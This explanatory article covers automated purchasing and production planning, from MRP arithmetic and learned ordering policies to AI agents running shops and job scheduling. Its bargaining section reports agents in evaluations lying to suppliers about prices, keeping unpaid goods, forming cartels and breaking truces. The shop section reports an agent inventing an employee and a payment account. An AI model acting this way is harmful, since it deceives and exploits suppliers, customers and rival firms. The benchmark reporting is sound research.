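# Automated supply chains: how AI systems order parts and schedule production without human intervention

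## How production is planned, and what automating it means

A supply chain is the sequence of firms that turns raw materials into a finished product and gets it to a customer, such as a steel mill, a bearing maker, a pump factory and a distributor. Every week, each firm has to decide what to buy, how much and when, and what to make on which machine. Clerks once worked this out on paper cards, but software now does most of the arithmetic and, in some firms, also sends the orders. A planning system is the software that turns expected demand into purchase orders and production schedules. An automated firm is one in which software makes and carries out most buying and production decisions without a person approving each one.

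### From a sales forecast to a delivery of parts

A firm that makes water pumps, for example, starts planning with a sales forecast, which managers adjust for things that can't be predicted from past sales, such as a coming promotion. Planners use the forecast to draw up the master production schedule, a list of how many of each finished product the firm will build each week. The schedule can differ a good deal from the forecast. If the forecast calls for more pumps than the plant can build in the spring, planners move some of the work into the winter and hold the pumps in stock. IBM's *Communications Oriented Production Information and Control System* (1972), an eight-volume design guide for computerised factories, laid out this sequence, which is still recognisable today.

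Planning also requires a bill of materials, the list of parts and quantities needed for one unit of a product. These lists nest, since a pump contains a motor and the motor has its own list. This becomes awkward when a product has many versions. In an example from IBM, a product has four options with 6, 6, 2 and 9 choices, which makes 648 possible versions, each with its own list and forecast. Keeping one list for the parts common to every version and one for each choice reduces the number of lists to 24.

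A pump manufacturer doesn't need to forecast demand for bearings, because it can multiply the number of pumps it will build by the number of bearings in each. Planners call this dependent demand, as opposed to the independent demand that comes from customers. Suppose the firm ignored this distinction and stocked each part separately, so that any one part was available 90% of the time. If shortages were independent, it would have all the parts for a pump with ten different parts only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Increasing each part's availability to 95% would raise that only to about 60%.

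Material requirements planning (MRP) calculates how many of each part a manufacturer needs and when. IEEE's *Materials requirements planning* defines it as a procedure that "explodes" demand through the bill of materials, subtracts existing stock and expected deliveries, and produces planned orders, each with a quantity and a release date.

Say 100 pumps are due at the start of week 6. Assembly takes one week, so the bearings have to be in the factory at the start of week 5. Each pump needs 4 bearings. The firm has 90 in stock, and 60 more are due in week 3 from an earlier order.

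- Gross need: 100 × 4 = 400 bearings
- Net need: 400 − 90 − 60 = 250 bearings
- Order date: start of week 5 − 3 weeks = start of week 2

The three weeks are the lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. Week by week the plan for the bearings looks like this:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for assembly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
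| Arriving from earlier order | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Arriving from new order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Left in stock | 90 | 90 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| New order to place | 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 150 bearings that the calculation subtracts are the firm's inventory position, which is stock on hand plus goods on order, minus orders still owed to customers. In this example, the firm owes customers no loose bearings.

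Real plans also include safety stock, which is inventory held to cover demand or delivery that differs from the forecast. If the pump maker wants to keep 50 bearings in reserve, the net need rises to 300. IBM's method for sizing safety stock multiplied the average forecast error over the lead time by a factor that depends on the service level, the share of demand the firm wants to fill straight from stock. With an average error of 10 units and a target of 98%, the safety stock is about 30 units. IBM meant this method mainly for goods with independent demand. It treated safety stock for components as an exception, and a firm could ask for delivery a few days early instead.

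Order size is another correction. A supplier that sells bearings in boxes of 100 will deliver 300, and 50 wait for the next batch. More generally a firm trades the cost of placing an order against the cost of holding stock, and the standard formula for the cheapest order size is

√(2 × cost per order × annual usage ÷ (annual holding rate × unit cost)).

With a cost per order of 100, a usage of 2,000 units a year, a holding rate of 20% and a unit cost of 20, this comes to 316 units. The formula assumes steady use, but IBM pointed out that use in factories is often uneven.

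The procedure then repeats down the bill of materials. If the firm machines its own pump shafts from steel bar, the bar must arrive by the day machining starts. The results are still only planned orders, database entries that commit nobody to anything. A planned order for a bought part becomes a commitment when a person or program releases it to a supplier as a purchase order. An order for a part the firm makes itself is released to the factory floor. Basic MRP uses fixed lead times and does not check whether the machines are free, so another program has to schedule the factory's work. It converts the planned orders into hours of work for each machine and shifts the dates where the load is too high.

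Sometimes the arithmetic gives an order date that has already passed. If the bearing supplier's lead time goes from three weeks to five, the order should have gone out a week before week 1. Someone then has to pay for faster delivery, find another supplier, take bearings from another product or tell the customer that the pumps will be late. Planners call this an exception, and exceptions take up much of their day.

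### How the calculation moved into software

Before MRP, firms mostly relied on reorder points, ordering more of an item when its stock fell to a set level. For an item that sells 100 units a week, takes three weeks to arrive and has a safety stock of 300, the reorder point is 600. Operations researchers gave such rules a rigorous mathematical basis. Under one well-known family, the (s,S) policies, a firm whose inventory position falls to s orders enough to bring it back up to S. *Assured autonomy* (2025) notes that theory had produced practical rules of this kind long before modern machine learning. According to GlobalSpec's *Manufacturing Information and Data Systems*, the weakness of reorder points was the assumption that future demand would mirror the past. That is a bad assumption for bearings in a factory that builds pumps in batches, because the factory may use none for three weeks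 and then 400 in a day.

MRP removed the assumption but required a great deal of calculation. This was tedious by hand, according to FutureLearn's *MRP and MRP II explained*, and the method spread only with computers. Joseph Orlicky formalised it at IBM in the 1960s. Accounts differ on where it began. *ERP timeline* (Andric, 2007) credits a joint effort by IBM and the tractor maker J.I. Case, while others name Black & Decker as the first user. Early systems rebuilt the whole plan from scratch every week or month. In 1972, IBM proposed a design that would recalculate only what had changed, daily or even continuously.

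Electronic data interchange, which spread from the 1970s, let one firm's computer send an order to another's in a standard format. No clerk had to retype the order, though a person still usually decided to send it. Over the same decades, material requirements planning (MRP) expanded to cover labour, machine capacity and money, and by the 1990s enterprise resource planning (ERP) software had put purchasing, production, sales and accounts on a common database. Machine-learning models trained on large records of past sales then began to take over demand forecasting.

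The newest approach uses AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent could in principle read a supplier's email, check the stock and place the order. Much of the evidence for agents that run the whole process comes from simulation. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that the best models outperformed human teams operating the same system, but that out-of-the-box agents remain unreliable in critical ways.

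The calculation itself is old. According to a National Academies chapter on human factors, once a machine has completely taken over a function, people after a while stop seeing it as automation. That has happened to the subtraction that gives 250 bearings. The changes now are in who approves the order, who handles the exceptions and who sets the objective.

### Approval, exceptions and objectives

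IBM wrote in 1972 that "inventories are managed by people, not by computer systems". In its design, an "inventory administrator" authorised the release of each purchase request, cancelled and rescheduled orders, and decided which product got a scarce part when the system had no clear answer. A buyer then chose the supplier and confirmed the order at a terminal. But IBM also wanted to automate most routine decisions. A code on each item's record set how much the buyer would intervene, and revised due dates for work on the factory floor could go directly to the scheduling program without going through the administrator. A design guide is weak evidence of what factories did, but it shows that a firm could already adjust human involvement item by item.

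Current products make approval an explicit setting. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, the documentation for its Dynamics 365 supply chain software, describes three ways to release planned orders. A planner can select and release them by hand. The firm can instead set a "time fence" of a certain number of days, and each planning run then releases every order whose start date falls inside it. With a one-week fence, the pump maker's bearing order would become a real purchase order in week 1 without anyone clicking anything. A stored query can also release matching orders on a regular schedule. Infor's *Firming Planned Orders* describes a similar switch, which determines whether a planned order for a bought part becomes a purchase order or only a requisition (a request for a purchase). The documentation doesn't show how many firms use these features.

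Decisions about exceptions are harder to hand over to software, and control over them can shift without anyone changing a setting. Under an initiative called "hands off the wheel", Amazon moved demand forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to algorithms. At first, managers could easily override the results, for instance by raising an order ahead of a brand's advertising campaign that the algorithm could not have predicted. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that anyone who overrode the system later had to justify it, and that staff became reluctant to do so even though they still had the formal power (*Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, Los Angeles Times, 2018).

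People have kept the job of setting objectives longer than any other part of planning. In a classical planning system, a manager picks the service level, say 98% for a profitable pump and 90% for a marginal one, and the order quantities follow from that choice. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) argues that people own the goal at every level of autonomy, and that the agent takes over the work of turning it into actions. At low levels, the agent only carries out tasks that people have defined. At higher levels it defines the tasks itself, then breaks the goal into smaller goals, and at the top it interprets what the goal means. I think people own the goal only in a weak sense at that point. A manager who tells an agent to "keep customers happy without tying up too much cash" still owns the goal, but the agent has in effect chosen whether the service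 level is 90% or 98%.

### Three degrees of autonomy

The simplest way to tell degrees of autonomy apart is to ask what happens to the bearing order if the buyer is off sick.

If the software only recommends orders, the order for 250 bearings waits in a list while the buyer is away, and no bearings arrive. If the software acts unless a person objects in time, the order appears in the buyer's queue on Monday with a notice that it will go out on Wednesday. The buyer can change or stop it before then, but without a response the order goes out and the bearings arrive. If the software acts alone, it places the order as soon as the calculation calls for it, without asking the buyer, so the buyer's absence makes no difference.

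Other scales divide the range of automation differently. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its ten-level scale includes a step at which a person has a limited time to veto the system's action. Engineers also speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reserves "out of the loop" for systems that act fully autonomously under all conditions, including errors and unexpected events. Software that places every routine order alone but passes a late delivery to a planner would not meet that standard.

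Even under the same setting, a planner's chance to veto an order can depend on when the order appears. Under Microsoft's time fence, a planned order may sit in the list for days before the fence reaches it, and a planner who reads the list can delete it. An order that first appears inside the fence can become a purchase order in the same planning run, before a planner has a chance to object.

How much autonomy a firm grants its software is also a separate question from how good the software is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues mainly that an agent's capability should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy a firm allows it. For example, a firm can own an excellent planning system and still require a person to approve every order.

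One firm will therefore usually use several degrees of automation at once. The pump maker might let software order bolts on its own, since a mistake costs little and the next order corrects it. Bearings are more expensive, so the buyer gets two days to object to an order. The software only recommends a new foundry to cast the pump housings, because that choice could bind the firm for years. Microsoft's settings allow part of this mixture, because a firm can set the time fence for a group of items, a single item or a particular plan. The time span of a decision also matters. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) sorted automation into low-level processes such as data entry, operational work such as coordinating production schedules, and tactical work such as forming a new supply chain, and found that researchers had explored tactical automation least.

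The degrees also interact, because each calculation feeds the next. Suppose a faulty forecast puts 200 pumps into the master production schedule where there should be 100. The gross need doubles to 800 bearings, but the firm still has only 150 to subtract, so the order rises from 250 to 650. A person who approves the master schedule each week has a chance to notice the error, but if software sets the schedule as well, people may not see the mistake until the bearings are delivered.

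## How software decides what to order and from whom

The pump maker also sells repair kits to plumbers. Demand for the kits is independent, meaning the firm can't calculate it from the production schedule as it does for bearings. Instead, the firm has to forecast demand, decide how much stock to hold, calculate the order size, pick a supplier, agree a price and send the order. Software has calculated stock levels and order sizes for decades. Newer systems learn the ordering rule from past data, and AI agents can attempt every step, including price negotiation.

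### The forecast, the target and the quantity

A forecast used for ordering has to give a range as well as an average. Suppose a firm sells an average of 100 kits a week with a standard deviation of 20, so sales fall between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. If it stocked only 100 kits each week, it would run short in about half of all weeks.

Ranges like this are easiest to estimate for products that sell often. When Amazon set out to automate its forecasts in 2012, textbook machine-learning methods did well on high-volume products but failed on those that sold only occasionally. Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning, recalls that the methods worked on perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products (*How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, TheWrap, excerpted from a book by Alex Kantrowitz). His team tested each new formula by simulating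 the previous year's orders and comparing the result with Amazon's actual numbers under human buyers.

The standard way to turn a range into a stock target comes from a puzzle about a newspaper seller, and is called the newsvendor model. Each morning the seller buys papers for the day. An unsold paper is a loss, and a customer who finds the stand empty is a missed profit. One more paper is worth buying as long as the expected profit from selling it exceeds the expected loss from being left with it. That stops being true once the chance that the stock covers the day's demand reaches

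cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of an excess unit).

A repair kit costs the pump maker $20. At a holding rate of 20% a year, keeping one unsold for a week costs about 7.7 cents. Suppose each kit that a plumber has to wait for costs the firm $3 a week in credits and lost goodwill, about 39 times as much. The shortage cost is then 39/40 of the two costs combined, so the firm should hold enough stock to have a 97.5% chance of not running out.

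If the firm orders every Monday and kits take three weeks to arrive, today's order arrives in three weeks and next Monday's in four. Until then, the kits in stock, those already on their way and today's order have to cover demand, which averages 400 kits over the four weeks. The standard deviation is 40 (20 × √4) rather than 80, because busy and quiet weeks partly cancel out. On a bell curve, 97.5% of outcomes lie below the average plus 1.96 standard deviations.

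- Target stock: 400 + 1.96 × 40 ≈ 478 kits
- Inventory position today: 350 kits
- Order: 478 − 350 = 128 kits

Planners call this the order-up-to rule. The position of 350 might be 50 kits on the shelf and 300 on order. The new order raises the position to 478. If plumbers buy 110 kits over the next week, it drops to 368 and the software orders 110 more. As long as the forecast doesn't change, each order replaces what the firm sold since the last one.

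The 97.5% is the chance of getting through the period without a shortage, not the share of demand the firm fills from stock. That share would be about 99.6% in this example, because most shortages would be small.

The cost of a shortage is hard to estimate, since it includes goodwill, but the target doesn't depend on it very strongly:

| Cost of a shortage compared with an excess kit | Chance of not running out | Target stock | Order today |
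|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 90% | 451 | 101 |
| 39 times | 97.5% | 478 | 128 |
| 99 times | 99% | 493 | 143 |

Assumptions about demand and delivery affect the target more than the shortage cost does. Getting the shortage cost wrong by a factor of four puts the target off by about 30 kits. If busy weeks come in runs, for example because a cold spell bursts pipes for a month, quiet weeks no longer offset them, and in the extreme case the target rises to 557. If demand is steady but the delivery time has a standard deviation of one week, the target is 611, so a firm that assumes its supplier is punctual can be off by 130.

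### Ordering rules learned from past data

The order-up-to rule also assumes that customers wait when an item is out of stock. A plumber who needs the kit today will buy it elsewhere, and the firm's records won't show that he wanted one. When sales are lost this way and deliveries take weeks, there is no simple formula for the best order. The best order depends on when each outstanding delivery will arrive, but the inventory position only gives the total stock on hand and on order.

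Reinforcement learning can decide how much to order without a formula. A program tries out decisions in a simulation, receives a score such as profit, and adjusts itself to raise the score. The result is a policy, here a neural network that calculates an order quantity from data such as current stock, open orders and recent sales.

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes such a policy from Amazon. The policy handles random supplier lead times, lost sales, price matching and demand that is correlated over time. The researchers converted historical data into a simulator. A simulator of this kind lets the program replay a past year with the same demand but with its own orders instead of the firm's. The replay is informative because the number of plumbers who want a kit doesn't usually depend on whether the firm ordered 100 or 200.

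Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, so a program can calculate how a slightly larger order in March would have changed the whole year's profit, and adjust the neural network that chooses orders accordingly. Madeka and colleagues report that their version, Direct Backprop, beat newsvendor rules and more generic reinforcement learning in simulation and in real deployments.

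The deployments are stronger evidence than the simulated results, because a policy trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's mistakes. Still, most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which had about 25 years of sales records. A pump maker with forty products has much less data, so it may gain little over the order-up-to rule or do worse.

At Amazon, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues later extended the method to perishable goods and to dual sourcing in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025). In dual sourcing, a firm buys the same item from two suppliers, typically a cheap slow one and an expensive fast one, so a policy must decide whom to buy from as well as how much. The researchers also built known properties of good policies into the network. One property of this kind is that a firm should never order more when it has more stock on hand,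 which a network might otherwise fail to learn from noisy data.

Such policies are hard to compare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) points out that inventory research lacks the shared test problems that other areas of machine learning rely on. If every team tests on its own data against its own version of the old rule, an outsider can't tell whether one policy is better or merely faced an easier test.

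Unlike the order-up-to rule or a learned policy, an AI agent can use information that nobody has put into a database. Suppose the kit supplier sends an email saying that its plant will close for two weeks. The order-up-to rule doesn't account for this until someone changes the lead time from three weeks to five. The stock then has to cover six weeks, the target rises to about 696, and today's order goes from 128 to 346. A learned policy doesn't account for the closure either, unless its inputs include a field for it. An agent can read the email, but it may then estimate the new quantity in prose instead of calculating it, and give a different number each time. It is probably best for the agent to read the email and correct the lead time, and for the formula to calculate the order.

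### Supplier, price and the order itself

A program that compares suppliers has to convert their differences into money. Suppose the current supplier charges $20 a kit and delivers in three weeks, and another charges $19 and delivers in seven. At 5,200 kits a year, the cheaper supplier saves $5,200. The longer wait raises the safety stock from 78 kits to 111, and the extra 33 kits cost about $125 a year to hold. If the firm pays for goods when they leave the supplier, the additional 400 kits in transit cost about another $1,500 a year.

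The slow supplier is still clearly the better choice by this calculation. Software that relies on it will tend to favour cheap, distant suppliers, because the calculation leaves out events that seldom appear in the data, such as a bankruptcy or a closed port. A buyer who prefers a nearby supplier may be taking those events into account without writing them down.

The simplest way to automate agreeing on a price is to stop bargaining. Until about 2016, Amazon's staff negotiated with brands over "lightning deals", its brief promotions. After that, the Los Angeles Times reported, suppliers used a portal that determined whether Amazon would accept an offer and how many units it would buy. This leaves little room for negotiation, since the supplier can only make another offer.

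Other programs trade one term of a contract against another. Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum, a maker of negotiation software, to bargain with suppliers its own buyers had no time for. Payment dates suit this kind of bargaining because both sides can gain. For example, a buyer with a $100,000 invoice due in 60 days might offer to pay in 10 days for a 2% discount. If the buyer can borrow at 8%, paying 50 days early costs it about $1,100, and it gets $2,000 off. A small supplier that borrows at 18% gives up $2,000 but saves about $2,500 in interest. A human buyer could do the same calculation, but might not bother to repeat it for hundreds of suppliers.

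Before sending an order, the program checks it against the firm's guardrails, which are fixed limits that an automated decision cannot exceed. With a guardrail of $5,000 per order, the program would send the usual order for 128 kits ($2,560) straight to the supplier's system, but hold the order for the 346 kits needed before the plant closure ($6,920) until a person reviewed it. The larger order is correct, but the guardrail still stops it because unusual orders are the most likely to be mistakes or responses to something important.

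### AI agents in charge of a small shop

Most evidence on agents that handle the entire sequence comes from shops and vending machines. These are much simpler to run than a factory, but an agent still has to find suppliers, place orders, set prices and stay solvent for months.

In 2025, Anthropic let a copy of its AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius could search the web, write to wholesalers, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

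In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the limit on orders in an AI agent's instructions, which said that the inventory held about 30 of each product and that the agent should not order "excessively larger than this". Nothing prevents an agent from ignoring an instruction like that, so it isn't a guardrail.

The agent handled the routine work reasonably well. It found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and reordered products when they ran low. But it lost money through poor pricing and judgement. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it began stocking metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of cubes and then sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that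 it would keep the request in mind. It also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and discussed restocking with an invented employee of Andon Labs. After someone questioned its staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The inventory system now always showed each item's cost, and the shop agent had to research a product before quoting a price or delivery date. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic counted the required research among the most effective changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied, and Anthropic noted that it ran on the same model as the shop agent and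 shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Even in this phase, Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface, so the agent had to check with a person before every purchase. Project Vend therefore provides useful evidence about how an agent chooses what to buy, but little about what happens when nobody checks its orders. The profits also depended partly on how hard people tried to cheat the agent. When Anthropic lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A pump maker's suppliers would have a stronger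 financial motive to cheat an agent than the reporters did.

Simulations let researchers repeat the test with many models. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each task was very simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and reliable suppliers go out of business. Each run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages and is scored by the final bank balance.

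The scores below combine Andon Labs' leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September.

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
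| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Each figure averages only five or six runs, and Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $1,100 for GPT-6 Astra, roughly its lead over GPT-6 Sol. The figures have risen by much more than that since February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with about $8,000. Running the agent for a simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra.

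According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times the best AI agent's score. The figure doesn't come from a person playing the benchmark, so it shows how much money the agents miss but doesn't prove that a typical shopkeeper would beat them.

The final balance also doesn't show why a model had a good or bad year. Andon Labs reports that the best models work at a steady rate and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Weaker models trust suppliers too easily. GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 a can for soda, and in one run it paid a supplier before it had an order specification, then learned that the supplier had closed.

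Limited memory also causes errors. There is a limit to how much text a model can process at once, so the software periodically condenses the history of the business into a summary, which loses details. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse at its highest reasoning setting than at a lower one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests this was because the longer reasoning reached that limit sooner and forced more than twice as many summaries. A purchasing agent might lose the price a supplier agreed to in spring. A conventional planning system stores that price in a database, which is another reason to keep the records and the arithmetic outside the model.

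Researchers have since built tests with online shops, a supermarket and shared warehouses, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists many of them. There are fewer results from real premises. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines with just over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, which comes to $90,000 a year. In September a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers, and the shop was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One new shop on an expensive street is weak evidence, since many human shopkeepers fail in the same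 way. But the contrast with the rising simulation scores is a reason not to treat those scores as forecasts of profit.

### How agents bargain

Language-model agents can bargain in ordinary emails, which no portal or formula could do, and some do it dishonestly. In one simulated run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, the same model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45, when the real price was $2.55.

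Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too. It also kept goods it had never paid for.

Lying can raise an agent's profit, as the false soda quote did, but an agent doesn't have to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests and has the highest score. Behaviour also changes from one model to the next in ways a buyer could hardly predict. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other agents, whereas its successor considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Installing an update may therefore change how a firm's software negotiates.

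When both buyer and seller are agents, the better model may gain at the other's expense. Andon Labs runs a competitive version of its vending test in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can trade with one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 directed its rivals to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Agreements between agents were also unreliable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi.

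In the September games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. These totals also depend on stocking and pricing, so they don't isolate the effect of better negotiating. An experiment could measure that effect more cleanly by keeping the goods and each side's limits the same and changing only the models. Still, a small supplier using a cheap model has some reason to worry about bargaining with a large customer that uses an expensive one.

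### How much firms have automated

Amazon's "hands off the wheel" programme shows how far a large firm can automate ordering without language models. It began in 2012 as Project Yoda. At first, vendor managers, the employees who bought from brands, saw the software's predictions next to their own work and could use or ignore them. In 2015 Amazon renamed the programme "hands off the wheel", and senior managers set high targets for the share of actions to be done without human involvement. Vendor managers sometimes needed approval from the head of the category to intervene.

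The programme eventually covered the whole retail organisation. TheWrap describes forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning as running "with the assistance of, or entirely through, automation", and negotiation as partly automated. That wording doesn't show how many orders went out without anyone looking at them.

Amazon also left many ordering decisions to the outside merchants on its marketplace, who own their stock and decide how much of it to buy. By 2015 the marketplace sold more than Amazon's retail team did, at about twice the operating margin, and in 2018 the company merged the two groups. The vendor managers' jobs therefore changed because of both the marketplace and better algorithms.

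Amazon now sells supply chain planning software to other businesses. Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Expands AI Supply Chain Push with Autonomous Agents* describes AI "teammates" that monitor inventory, look for the causes of problems and recommend actions. People review the most critical issues. The agents, as described, mostly make recommendations, although the article calls them autonomous. It reports no measured results.

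Firms that talked to TechTarget about their purchasing and logistics were mostly cautious. Hexion, a chemicals manufacturer, plans six AI uses in procurement over 18 months, including one that uses market news to speed up buying decisions. The founder of Essentia, a mattress maker, built his own tools to update purchasing projections with every sale and every change in freight costs. He says he no longer overbuys raw materials. Mercury, a medical shipping company, got reliable answers from its chatbot only after blocking its access to most company data, because old files contradicted newer ones. Mercury's chief executive doesn't expect to use AI autonomously for work that involves many parties and complex judgements.

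Software vendors disagree about what is holding customers back. David Vallejo of SAP, a large maker of business software, told TechTarget that the technology is probably more mature than customers' trust in it. He said that companies want a person to approve decisions that affect other firms or promises to customers, but can let many smaller decisions run without approval. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, which sells supply chain software, put more of the blame on the agents, which struggle when conditions differ from what they were programmed for. The vending-machine tests support Burchett's explanation, since more trust wouldn't stop an agent from paying a supplier that has closed.

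In June 2026, SAP, which sells supply chain software, wrote that 90% of AI use cases remain stuck in pilots, but it gave no source for the figure. The same article claims that AI agents have made procurement workflows 20 to 30% more efficient and helped to cut inventory by 20 to 30%, without saying at which firms, over what period or compared with what. It draws on interviews with leaders at six companies, but these companies were all investing in AI for planning, so they can't represent firms in general. One of them has deployed more than 1,000 AI agents, but that number doesn't show whether any of the agents can place an order. Another cut its response time to disruptions by about 95% after centralising electronics orders for some 30 plants and redesigning its crisis procedures, and much of that gain may have come from the reorganisation.

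The 90% figure is also weak evidence of how many orders software places alone. It counts AI projects, and a firm that lets an ordinary planning system release every order inside Microsoft's time fence may have no AI project. Automatic ordering by fixed rules could be common even if AI agents still place few orders. To find out, researchers would have to ask firms what share of last month's purchase orders went out without a person reading them, and how many of those the firms later had to cancel.

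## How software schedules production

Material requirements planning gives the pump maker a due date for each batch of parts, but not the sequence in which a machine should work on them. If shafts, valve stems and spare parts are all waiting for the same lathe on Monday morning, the sequence can determine whether Friday's pumps leave on time.

### The scheduling problem

A production schedule assigns a machine and a start time to every step of every job. A job is a batch of work, such as 100 pump shafts. Its steps usually have a fixed order, since the factory can't polish a shaft before cutting it. Each machine works on one job at a time, and some jobs have due dates. Switching a machine to a different job can require a changeover, such as replacing a tool or cleaning out paint. If changing from blue paint to white takes an hour of cleaning and from white to blue takes ten minutes, painting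 the white pumps first saves 50 minutes.

Suppose three jobs go through a cutting machine and then a finishing machine. Job A needs 3 hours of cutting and 2 of finishing, B needs 1 and 4, and C needs 4 and 1. The order makes a large difference to when everything is done:

| Order | Cutting (hours) | Finishing (hours) | All done |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | B 0–1, A 1–4, C 4–8 | B 1–5, A 5–7, C 8–9 | Hour 9 |
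| C, A, B | C 0–4, A 4–7, B 7–8 | C 4–5, A 7–9, B 9–13 | Hour 13 |

The finishing machine does 7 hours of work either way. In the first order it spends 2 hours waiting for parts, and in the second it spends 6.

Johnson's rule, published by the mathematician S. M. Johnson in 1954, finds the best order for jobs on two machines. The scheduler finds the shortest time on the list and places that job as early as possible if it is a cutting time, or as late as possible if it is a finishing time. The scheduler then crosses the job off and repeats the process. Here the shortest time is one hour, for cutting B and for finishing C, so B goes first, C goes last and A goes in between. Starting with a job that is quick to cut gives the finishing machine work soon, and ending with one that is quick to finish leaves little to do after the cutting is over. No order can take less than 9 hours, because the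 cutting takes 8 and the last job still needs at least 1 hour of finishing.

That is the best order only if the objective is to finish everything early. If a customer needs C by hour 5, the factory has to cut C first, and the best remaining order (C, B, A) takes 11 hours.

Johnson's rule doesn't extend to most real factories, and nobody knows a quick method that always finds the best schedule for them. If ten machines each process the same ten jobs, each machine can take them in 3,628,800 orders, which gives about 4 × 10⁶⁵ combinations across all ten machines. Many are impossible because they contradict the order of a job's steps, but a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 10⁴⁹ years to go through them all. A program can easily check whether a single schedule is valid by looking for steps that overlap or come in the wrong order.

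### Rules for choosing the next job

The simplest scheduling software uses a rule to pick the next job whenever a machine becomes free. *Mamba Meets Scheduling* (2026) lists several such dispatching rules that are widely used in industry, including first in first out, shortest processing time and most work remaining. These rules take almost no computing and keep working when a machine breaks down, but they don't account for what happens later. For example, the software may rush a job through the lathe even though the job will then wait a day for a grinder that is under repair.

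Reinforcement learning, which Amazon used to set order quantities, can also train a neural network to choose the next job, with an early finish as the goal. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared two networks of this kind with fixed rules. These are the averages for ten standard test problems (swv01 to swv10):

| How the next job is chosen | Time above the best known schedule |
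|---|---|
| First come, first served | 41% |
| At random | 38% |
| Most work remaining | 34% |
| Shortest processing time | 29% |
| Neural network (either version) | 18% |

The rule "first come, first served" did slightly worse than choosing at random. The networks beat every fixed rule, but their schedules were still much worse than those other programs had found by searching for longer.

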